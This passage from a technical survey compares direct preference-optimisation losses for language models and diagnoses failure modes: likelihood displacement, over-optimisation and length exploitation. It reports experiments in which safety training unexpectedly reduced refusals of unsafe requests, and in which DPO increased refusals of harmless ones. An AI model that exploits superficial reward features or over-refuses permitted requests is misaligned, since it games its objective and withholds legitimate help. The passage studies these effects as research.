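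Computing $z$ exactly would mean sampling from the policy, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased and needs an extra pass through the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a person's own reference point would be biased too, but this analogy doesn't show that the bias is harmless. In one experiment, removing $z$ lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about four points.

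KTO gives little weight to examples far from the reference point, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. KTO's weight is proportional to $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, where $v$ is the distance from the reference point, positive when the example is on the side that matches its label. This is 0.25 at $v=0$, 0.10 at $v=-2$ and 0.007 at $v=-5$. Good responses mislabelled as bad therefore tend to have little effect on training under KTO, but so do correct labels that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data if the policy underfits.

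*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, about ten times DPO's usual rate. It also recommends choosing $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, the weights on each desirable and undesirable example, so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With ten bad responses for every good one, $\lambda_D$ could be between 10 and 15 if $\lambda_U=1$.

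In the KTO paper's experiments, the method usually matched DPO, even when its training data came from splitting preference pairs into separate examples. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still did better than DPO after 90% of the desirable responses were discarded. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with KTO on one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons with the answers in the dataset, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The uncertainty on each figure is almost four points, so KTO roughly matched DPO with 72% less data. On GSM8K the gap was much larger, 53.5% against 40.0%, but later comparisons do not show an advantage of that size.

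KTO uses DPO's implicit reward but does not follow from the KL-penalised objective. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it from a model of how people value outcomes. They replaced Kahneman and Tversky's curve with the logistic function because the original was numerically unstable.

### SimPO: average log-probability without a reference model

Meng and colleagues objected that DPO's reward does not match how a model generates text. The reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, but generation depends only on the policy's probability. A preferred response can therefore have the higher ratio and still be less probable than the rejected one. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

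Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses that average as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is a target for the preferred response's lead in reward. The loss is 0.693 when the lead equals $\gamma$, the same as DPO's loss when the two rewards are equal. Dividing by length is necessary because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Without the division, a policy trained to favour a long response has to inflate the probability of long text in general. Meng and colleagues found that a policy trained this way produced longer and worse answers.

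Dividing by length can reverse which response scores higher. If the preferred response in the hand-worked pair has 40 tokens and the other has 50, their total log-probabilities of −42 and −45 become averages of −1.05 and −0.90. The dispreferred response now has the higher average. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $-2.1+1.8-1=-1.3$, and the loss is 1.54.

Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. These $\beta$ values are not comparable to those used in DPO, because they multiply an average log-probability per token rather than a log ratio of whole-response probabilities.

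Without a reference model, nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point. To limit drift, Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate, varied data and the tendency of large models to retain what they know, and they measured a low KL divergence in their own runs. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but DPO can make much the same saving by storing the reference log-probabilities in advance. The doubling of memory that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes to a separate reference model is therefore largely avoidable.

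SimPO was designed directly, though it is partly connected to the penalised objective. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that it resembles a method whose reference model makes every response equally likely. A KL penalty towards such a model encourages variety but does nothing to preserve fluent text. Even this interpretation does not account for SimPO's length normalisation or fixed lead $\gamma$.

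### ORPO: preferences and imitation in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the separate supervised stage as well as the reference model. It starts from a pretrained model and adds a preference term to the imitation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so it does not shrink with length. The imitation term is meant to keep the text sensible, which is the reference model's role in DPO.

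If both responses in the hand-worked pair have 50 tokens, their values of $p$ are 0.432 and 0.407. The difference in log-odds is 0.103, so the preference term is 0.643 before weighting. With $\lambda=0.1$, it adds only 0.064 to an imitation loss of 0.84. The preferred responses must therefore be good enough to imitate, and weak pairs like those Geng and colleagues used with DPO would be a poor choice.

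Combining the stages also appears to make the result worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses with AI ratings. The original one-stage ORPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval. Restoring the separate supervised fine-tuning stage that ORPO was meant to eliminate, then training on the preference term alone, raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. In a related setup, multiplying the log-odds by a tuned $\beta$ added another 3.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues add that the log-odds score, unlike DPO's ratio, does not come from a reinforcement learning objective.

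### Losses that use ratings

A preference label shows which of two responses is better, but not by how much. Many datasets also record how much better, because an AI judge rated every response before the ratings were converted into pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes three losses that use this information.

Their first, RDPO, adds the rating $\hat r$ to the reward in the KL-penalised objective, with weight $\beta/\beta_1$. Repeating the DPO derivation gives

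$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(u-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right)\right]$$

The margin has to exceed a lead that grows with the gap between the two responses' ratings. With $\beta=0.1$, $\beta_1=0.5$ and a rating gap of 2, the required lead is 0.4. The hand-worked pair, which has a margin of 0.2, then has a loss of 0.798 instead of 0.598. Choosing a smaller $\beta_1$ means placing more confidence in the ratings. According to *AMaPO* (2025), an earlier method called ODPO also subtracted a reward difference for each pair.

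RDPO counts the quality of a response twice, once through the preference labels and once through the ratings. If the ratings equalled the true rewards and both $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ were 0.1, RDPO would have the same optimal policy as DPO with $\beta=0.05$. Adding ratings without raising $\beta$ therefore also weakens the KL penalty.

The second loss, RIPO, makes the same change to IPO, with a squared distance from a target of ½ in place of the logistic function. The third, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared error between the margin and the rating gap:

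$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma(u)+\frac{\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-u\big)^2}{2V}\right]$$

This loss follows from maximum likelihood if we assume that rating gaps have normally distributed errors with variance $V$ and are independent of the preference labels given the prompt and responses. Because the loss has separate terms for the ratings and the labels, they can come from different response pairs. The resulting policy is still the KL-penalised optimum for the fitted reward.

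Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings can reduce the amount of data needed. Their bound for DPO contains a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and the bounds for RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid this exponential growth. Ratings help because they can measure the gap between two rewards directly. Under the logistic function, the higher-reward response is preferred in 99.3% of comparisons when the gap is 5 and in 99.8% when it is 6, so distinguishing these gaps from preferences alone takes many labels. The guarantee weakens as the ratings become less accurate, but it still holds with some error.

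In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO, IPO, SimPO and a method that used ratings alone. RIPO did less well. The team tried five values of $\beta_1$ and $V$ on one model and reused the best for the other two, so the results don't seem to depend on careful tuning. However, the judge's ratings must be meaningful, and a systematic bias in them would affect both the size and direction of each update.

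### Derivation and practice

Deriving a loss from the penalised objective shows what policy training would produce if it reached the loss's minimum. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, argue that practical runs rarely reach that minimum, so the gradient during training matters more. They designed their loss by choosing the gradient first. One term favours the preferred response without using the reference model, and another pulls the probabilities of both responses back towards their reference values.

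The researchers compared Suan with DPO, IPO and a safety variant of DPO on eight families of open models. DPO made the models much safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. IPO caused few extra refusals but made the models only slightly safer. Suan best balanced safety against unnecessary refusals, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers chose its settings through their own tests and ran the other methods with published defaults. IPO's result may also reflect the strength of its penalty more than the shape of its loss, since a policy that changed less in training would be expected to show the same pattern.

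### Whether the choice matters

Tang and colleagues made one of the first controlled comparisons, on a summarisation task with an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained with several functions $g$ and a range of values of $\beta$. The curves of quality against KL divergence were much the same for each loss, with similar peaks, but the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and nearer 10 for most of the others. They concluded that choosing $\beta$ well mattered more than choosing the function.

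Meng and colleagues found larger differences. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on public data, SimPO had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO, 11.8% for IPO and 10.9% for SLiC-HF. But when Geng and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO on their weak pairs, trying several settings, the average over 11 benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 62.4 and the AlpacaEval score from 36.1 to 28.4.

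Gorbatovski and colleagues tested eight losses from the same starting model, searching at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. Differences appeared with Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term, which depend only on the gap between the two responses, scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge. The other four, which push each response up or down separately, scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Earlier work had mostly overlooked this division. Whether a loss scored responses by a ratio to the reference model or by an odds ratio made no consistent difference.

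Their explanation is that separate pushes can shift the scores of all responses to a prompt together, which uses some of the model's capacity without improving the ranking. Such shifts do not change a pairwise loss, for the same reason that the partition function cancels in DPO. The gap was small when the task was very easy or too hard for the model. KTO also scores responses one at a time, but it was not among the eight, so the result is only indirect evidence against splitting existing pairs to use KTO.

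Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, with five runs each of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but after correction for multiple comparisons no variant was significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO with 80.2%. Li estimates that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size.

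That estimate is probably too low for the loss, since the four methods differ by more than five points at the larger size. Five runs are also too few to rule out a gain of a few points. The SimPO results are weak evidence about the method as designed, because Li used $\beta=0.1$ and its designers recommend at least 2. With $\beta=0.1$, a preferred response needs tokens about 150 times as probable as those of its rival to reach the required lead of 0.5, so the weight on each pair hardly falls during training. The reversal between sizes is also partly due to formatting, since SimPO's larger model gave its answers in the form the grader expected unusually often. On harder mathematics problems, the five training methods that Li compared at the smaller size differed by only half a point.

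Changes in data have had effects larger than most of these gaps, as Curci and colleagues found when they compared judged responses with single pairs of models. With ordinary preference pairs, a developer loses little by starting with DPO and putting effort into the data, $\beta$ and the learning rate. The better reasons to choose another loss are practical, such as having single-response feedback, trustworthy ratings, or labels so one-sided that DPO's penalty stops working.

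The last column of the table shows whether each loss follows from a KL-penalised reward objective. The memory column includes the reference model even where stored log-probabilities could replace it.

| Method | Data needed | Models in memory | Assumption about preferences | Follows from the penalised objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Policy, reference | Bradley–Terry | Yes |
| IPO | Pairs drawn from one distribution | Policy, reference | None about their form; average win probability is the goal | Yes |
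| SLiC-HF, original | Pairs with preferred responses worth imitating | Policy | The preferred response should lead by a fixed amount | No |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Policy, reference | People judge a response against a reference point | No |
| SimPO | Pairs | Policy | Bradley–Terry on average log-probabilities, with a required lead | No |
| ORPO | Pairs with preferred responses worth imitating | Policy | Logistic in the difference of log-odds | No |
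| RDPO | Pairs with rating gaps | Policy, reference | Bradley–Terry; nothing about errors in ratings | Yes, with ratings added to the reward |
| RIPO | Pairs with rating gaps | Policy, reference | No Bradley–Terry assumption | Yes, with ratings added to the reward |
| ML-RDPO | Pairs and rating gaps, which may come from different responses | Policy, reference | Bradley–Terry, with normal errors in rating gaps | Partly; maximum likelihood supplies the reward |

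## Signs that a run is going wrong

A DPO run can go wrong while its loss falls smoothly, and switching to another loss rarely removes the risk. One sign is that the preferred responses in the data become less probable even as their margin over the rejected responses grows. Another is that the policy's own answers improve for a while and then get worse. Both happen because the loss constrains only the relative probabilities of responses in the data, which leaves most of the policy undetermined.

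### Preferred responses that become less probable

In the pair worked by hand earlier, the policy's log-probabilities were −42 and −45, the reference model's were −43 and −44, and the margin at $\beta=0.1$ was 0.2. If both of the policy's values fall by 10, to −52 and −55, the margin is still 0.2 and the loss is still 0.598, but each response is about 22,000 times less probable. The IPO and hinge losses depend on the same margin, so they do not change either.

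The loss can fall during a run while the average log-probability of the preferred responses also falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because probabilities sum to 1, other responses must gain the probability that the preferred ones lose. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists it as a critical issue for direct methods.

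Researchers had previously attributed falls in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training pairs or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues tested a case with almost none of these complications. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with single-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

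| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
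| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers were opposites, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" with a space in front. When they were near-synonyms, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. Skipping the initial fine-tuning or replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

### Where the probability goes

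A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the token. When answers are one token long, the DPO gradient moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points the same way, whether or not the token appears in the data.

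Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Yes is (1, 0), No is (−1, 0) and Never is (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the text vector along (0.5, −1). A full step changes the score of Yes by +0.5, No by −0.5 and Never by −1.75. Starting probabilities of 0.2 for Yes, 0.6 for No and 0.2 for Never become 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The model now favours No over Never more strongly, as intended, but Yes gains the most probability. This happens because Never expresses stronger disagreement than No, so a step away from Never is also a step towards agreement.

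Razin and colleagues prove a general version in which the token vectors change during training too. The preferred token loses more probability the more closely its vector aligns with the dispreferred token's. For longer responses, the vectors that the network computes for each partial response, its hidden embeddings, also matter. This leads to a similarity measure for a pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

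$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and dispreferred responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses very similarly, even if their wording differs.

The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 preference pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been suggested as a predictor, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often have a longer dispreferred response, so a length-normalised version of the score is better for filtering data.

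*Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that, in tests with the small model Pythia 410M on ordinary dialogue data, probability became concentrated on outputs the model already produced with high confidence. The probability of responses that were already unlikely fell disproportionately.

### Lost refusals

Displacement was clearly harmful when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. In those pairs, a separate reward model chose the preferred response.

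The training was meant only to increase refusals, but it reduced them. Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate fall again. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. This matters for iterated DPO, which routinely trains a policy on pairs of its own answers. As the policy improves, the two answers grow more alike, so it learns less from a forced choice between them, and training on that choice causes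 more likelihood displacement.

### DPO-Positive and other added terms

DPO-Positive, which Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, credit to Pal and colleagues (2024), adds a penalty whenever the preferred response falls below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u-\lambda\,\max\{0,\,-r_\theta(x,y_w)\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the margin, $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500. With $\lambda=5$, the loss on the hand-worked pair stays at 0.598 because the preferred response is above its reference value. The shifted pair has the same margin, but its preferred response is 9 below the reference value, so its implicit reward is −0.9. The penalty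 is $5\times0.9=4.5$, which raises the loss to 4.31. While the penalty applies, the upward push on the preferred response is $1+\lambda$ times the downward push on the other.

The abbreviation DPOP is ambiguous, since *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it for a different method, which penalises a response that a model has generated.

Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive's penalty switches off once the preferred response is back at its reference probability. Training can then still push the loss towards its minimum by making the dispreferred response less and less likely, with the freed probability going to responses outside the data. In a toy problem with four prompts and four responses each, DPO-Positive kept the preferred responses near their starting probability but hardly raised it, and some responses outside the data became more likely. It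 did better with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, making the preferred responses more likely while staying close to the reference model.

A simpler remedy adds an imitation loss on the preferred response, with weight $\alpha$, but it is sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. In DPO the coefficient on the preferred response's log-probability is at most $\beta$, so with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$ the imitation term is at least ten times as strong. In Cho and colleagues' run, the imitation term pushed the probability of the preferred responses towards 1 and moved the policy far from the reference.

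Bounded DPO replaces the policy's probability of the dispreferred response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture cannot approach zero, so lowering the policy's probability of that response soon stops reducing the loss. If the mixture is equal, each prompt has one pair, and the loss decreases at every step, the policy's probability of the preferred response never falls below half the reference model's.

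The table gives scores for these remedies on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and chat (length-corrected AlpacaEval 2). The Qwen results come from Cho and colleagues, and the Llama results from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026).

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
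| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 | 4.3 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 | – |
| DPO without the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores | – | – | – | 8.1 |

The gains on Qwen are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. On Llama, DPO-Positive and the imitation term lost most of DPO's improvement over the fine-tuned model's score of 3.7. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* promotes a rival method, which scored 14.4 by using the hard pairs for imitation instead of contrast, and the remedies might do better with more tuning. Even so, preventing displacement doesn't reliably improve answers. Filtering can also take longer than training. Computing CHES scores for 60,000 pairs took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, while training on all the pairs took 40.

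### Proximalized Preference Optimization

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace displacement to a part of the DPO loss that covers too few responses. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and $u$ is the margin in its favour. Since $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)=-\left(p-\tfrac12\right)u-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(u)+\log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

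The part with $p$ contains the preference labels. Over a whole dataset, it raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to how far the response's average win rate is above or below one half. The remaining part is smallest at $u=0$, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. It contains no labels, so it could include responses that nobody has judged.

DPO computes this second part only on the labelled pairs, where lowering the probabilities of both responses together does not raise the loss. If it covered every possible response, lowering the labelled ones would create margins between them and all the others, which would raise the loss. Guo and colleagues prove that with full coverage, any optimal policy has determined probabilities for the labelled responses, not just determined ratios between them.

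Full coverage would require a sum over all responses. Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) avoids it by treating all unlabelled responses to a prompt as one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\hat s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

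The first average is over labelled responses, and $\hat s(y)$ is a response's observed win rate minus one half. The second average also includes the hyper response. $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is the Bernoulli distribution with success probability $q$, so the KL term grows as the policy's predicted preference moves away from an even split. The weight $\alpha$ must be large enough for an optimum to exist. For paired data, one such value makes PRO the same as DPO with added artificial comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response.

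In the three-response example, suppose the only label prefers B to A, and C is the hyper response. DPO would widen the gap between B and A without limit and leave C's probability undetermined. PRO, with $\beta=1$ and half the sampling weight on the hyper response, has its optimum at probabilities of 0.294 for A, 0.507 for B and 0.199 for C, which is almost exactly C's reference probability of 0.2. With real responses of hundreds of tokens, the hyper response has a probability of nearly 1 under both models, so its implicit reward is nearly 0. The invented ties then pull each labelled response's implicit reward towards zero, which stops the probabilities of both responses in the pair from falling together.

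Guo and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on a public dialogue dataset at $\beta=0.1$. Under DPO, responses grew sharply longer and the win rate dropped substantially, while under PRO both length and win rate stayed near their first measured values. Average length also grew under KTO, which isn't contrastive, from 113.6 to 235.6. With Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback and the best $\beta$ for each method, PRO scored 20.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and 29.0 on IFEval, compared with 18.4% and 19.2 for DPO. DPO scored half a point higher than PRO on ARC, a science test.

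PRO adds a setting, $\alpha$, that can greatly affect the win rate. When the researchers discarded 99% of the desirable responses in a version for single-response feedback, the win rate was 5.6% at $\alpha=2.5$ and 57.2% at $\alpha=17.5$. All these results come from the method's designers, but PRO has the clearest theoretical answer to displacement among these remedies, and it needs no extra sampling.

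### Why some fall is expected

A falling log-probability is not always a fault. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason in their 2024 study of over-optimisation. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its own samples. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

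If the preferred responses are distributed like samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio of policy to reference probability is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. The policy has to change to improve, so the preferred responses must lose some log-probability on average.

The three-response example has the same property without any such fine-tuning. Suppose people compare pairs sampled from the reference model and choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. At the exact optimum, the average log-ratio is −0.02 for preferred responses and −0.44 for dispreferred ones, so even a correctly trained policy shows a small fall for preferred responses. A wins most often because the reference model produces it so often, but the optimal policy produces less of A and more of B.

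Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of the fall in likelihood and found that quality first rose and then declined. They concluded that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and can be necessary for improvement. The Llama results for DPO-Positive and the imitation term fit this view.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* helps explain how answers can improve while recorded responses become much less probable. In DPO runs with Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response 22,000 times less probable, even if the probabilities of all the other tokens stay the same. An alarming drop in a response's log-probability can therefore come from only one or two tokens.

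The paper's remedy penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses, using the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities. It mainly restored the outlying tokens and left the rest alone. On this model, AlpacaEval scores rose by more than 20% in relative terms and general benchmark scores by more than 9%. Some of the fall was therefore avoidable, even in runs that had improved the policy.

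### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no fixed reward model to exploit, but quality still declines if training pushes the policy too far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study was the first to establish this systematically. It includes the runs on Reddit summaries described earlier, which used Pythia models of three sizes and seven values of $\beta$. The study trained policies with DPO, IPO and the hinge form of SLiC-HF, all on the same 92,000 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

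For all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model began to grow, then fell as it grew further. Within single runs too, the weakly penalised policies that peaked after a quarter of the data got worse as the divergence kept growing. Repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain this decline, because it began before the policies had been trained on most of the pairs even once.

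The smallest model drifted furthest and began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses did at the same $\beta$, and the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. The same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty in IPO, so part of this advantage probably comes from how $\beta$ is scaled. Gemma 2 2B showed similar humps on a dialogue dataset with DPO and SLiC-HF.

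Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a curve from earlier work on two-stage training:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times that of the best policy. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the curve did, so the results support a rise followed by a fall more than they support this particular formula.

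*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reproduced the basic finding on Reddit summaries, with a reward model as the judge in place of GPT-4. In those runs, stopping at a $d$ of about 5.5, or a divergence of about 30, avoided the decline. The paper's alternative, which reweights the training examples, kept the policy closer to the reference and showed no decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats over-optimisation in direct methods as an established result.

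The usual training statistics did not show that a run was going wrong. Implicit-reward accuracy was an equally poor predictor of the win rate for SLiC-HF and DPO. For IPO, the two measures had a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared within each model size.

### Length as an easy feature to exploit

Human preference data often favour longer answers, and DPO exaggerates the tendency. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving. To measure the effect, they sampled answers to held-out prompts from each policy and tested how well an answer's length alone predicted its log-ratio.

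Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference. These results suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad. A strong KL penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in a useful direction.

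With a length correction added to DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did better on a length-corrected measure. But the policy could also exploit features other than length, and its win rate still rose and fell as before. In part of the range, the win rate was below that of ordinary DPO.

### Finite data leave the loss undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues explain both signs with a small example. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two labels. One prefers the first response to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. The third response appears in neither label. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy does too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfies this, and so does (0, 0, 1), though only as a limit because the log-ratios are undefined at zero. A policy such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has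 exactly the minimum loss of 0.693 per label. The probabilities of both labelled responses can therefore fall almost to zero, and that of the unseen response can rise almost to one, without changing the loss.

The KL penalty in the original objective would distinguish the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, the policies' divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 2.30. But DPO never computes this divergence on the policy's own responses. Its derivation replaces the penalty with log-ratios, and this substitution is valid only if the comparisons cover all the responses the reference model might give.

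Real preference datasets cover very few of the possible responses. One pair per prompt determines at most one number, the difference between two log-ratios, but the policy has to assign a probability to every possible response. If each pair is a matrix row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the dispreferred one and 0 everywhere else, the matrix has far fewer rows than columns, so many different policies produce the same margins. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while putting probability on unseen responses.

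Preference pairs don't fully determine a separate reward model either, and Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response can remove the remaining freedom. PRO's hyper response similarly serves as a fixed point for measuring the labelled responses. But a reward model's errors on unseen text affect the policy only through later optimisation, whereas in DPO each setting of the parameters already assigns probabilities to that text.

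The loss has many solutions, so the starting point, the network and the length of training determine which one a run approaches. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three branches at each step. They first fine-tuned it on three paths, then trained it on one preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to paths outside the preference data, at each of three values of $\beta$. Repeated DPO runs reached quite different solutions, as one would expect if the loss has no single solution.

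More pairs reduce this freedom, and so do pairs that cover the responses the policy is likely to give. Some errors would remain even with unlimited data, because a real network cannot express every policy.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who notices responses getting longer may add a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace the length bias with another bias. Features such as length, confident wording and agreement with the user are correlated with one another, and each gives some information about quality. If a correction reduces the reward for one of them, the policy can gain reward through the others.

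They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. They used three penalty levels, with four random seeds for each.

| Measure | No length charge | Strongest length charge |
|---|---|---|
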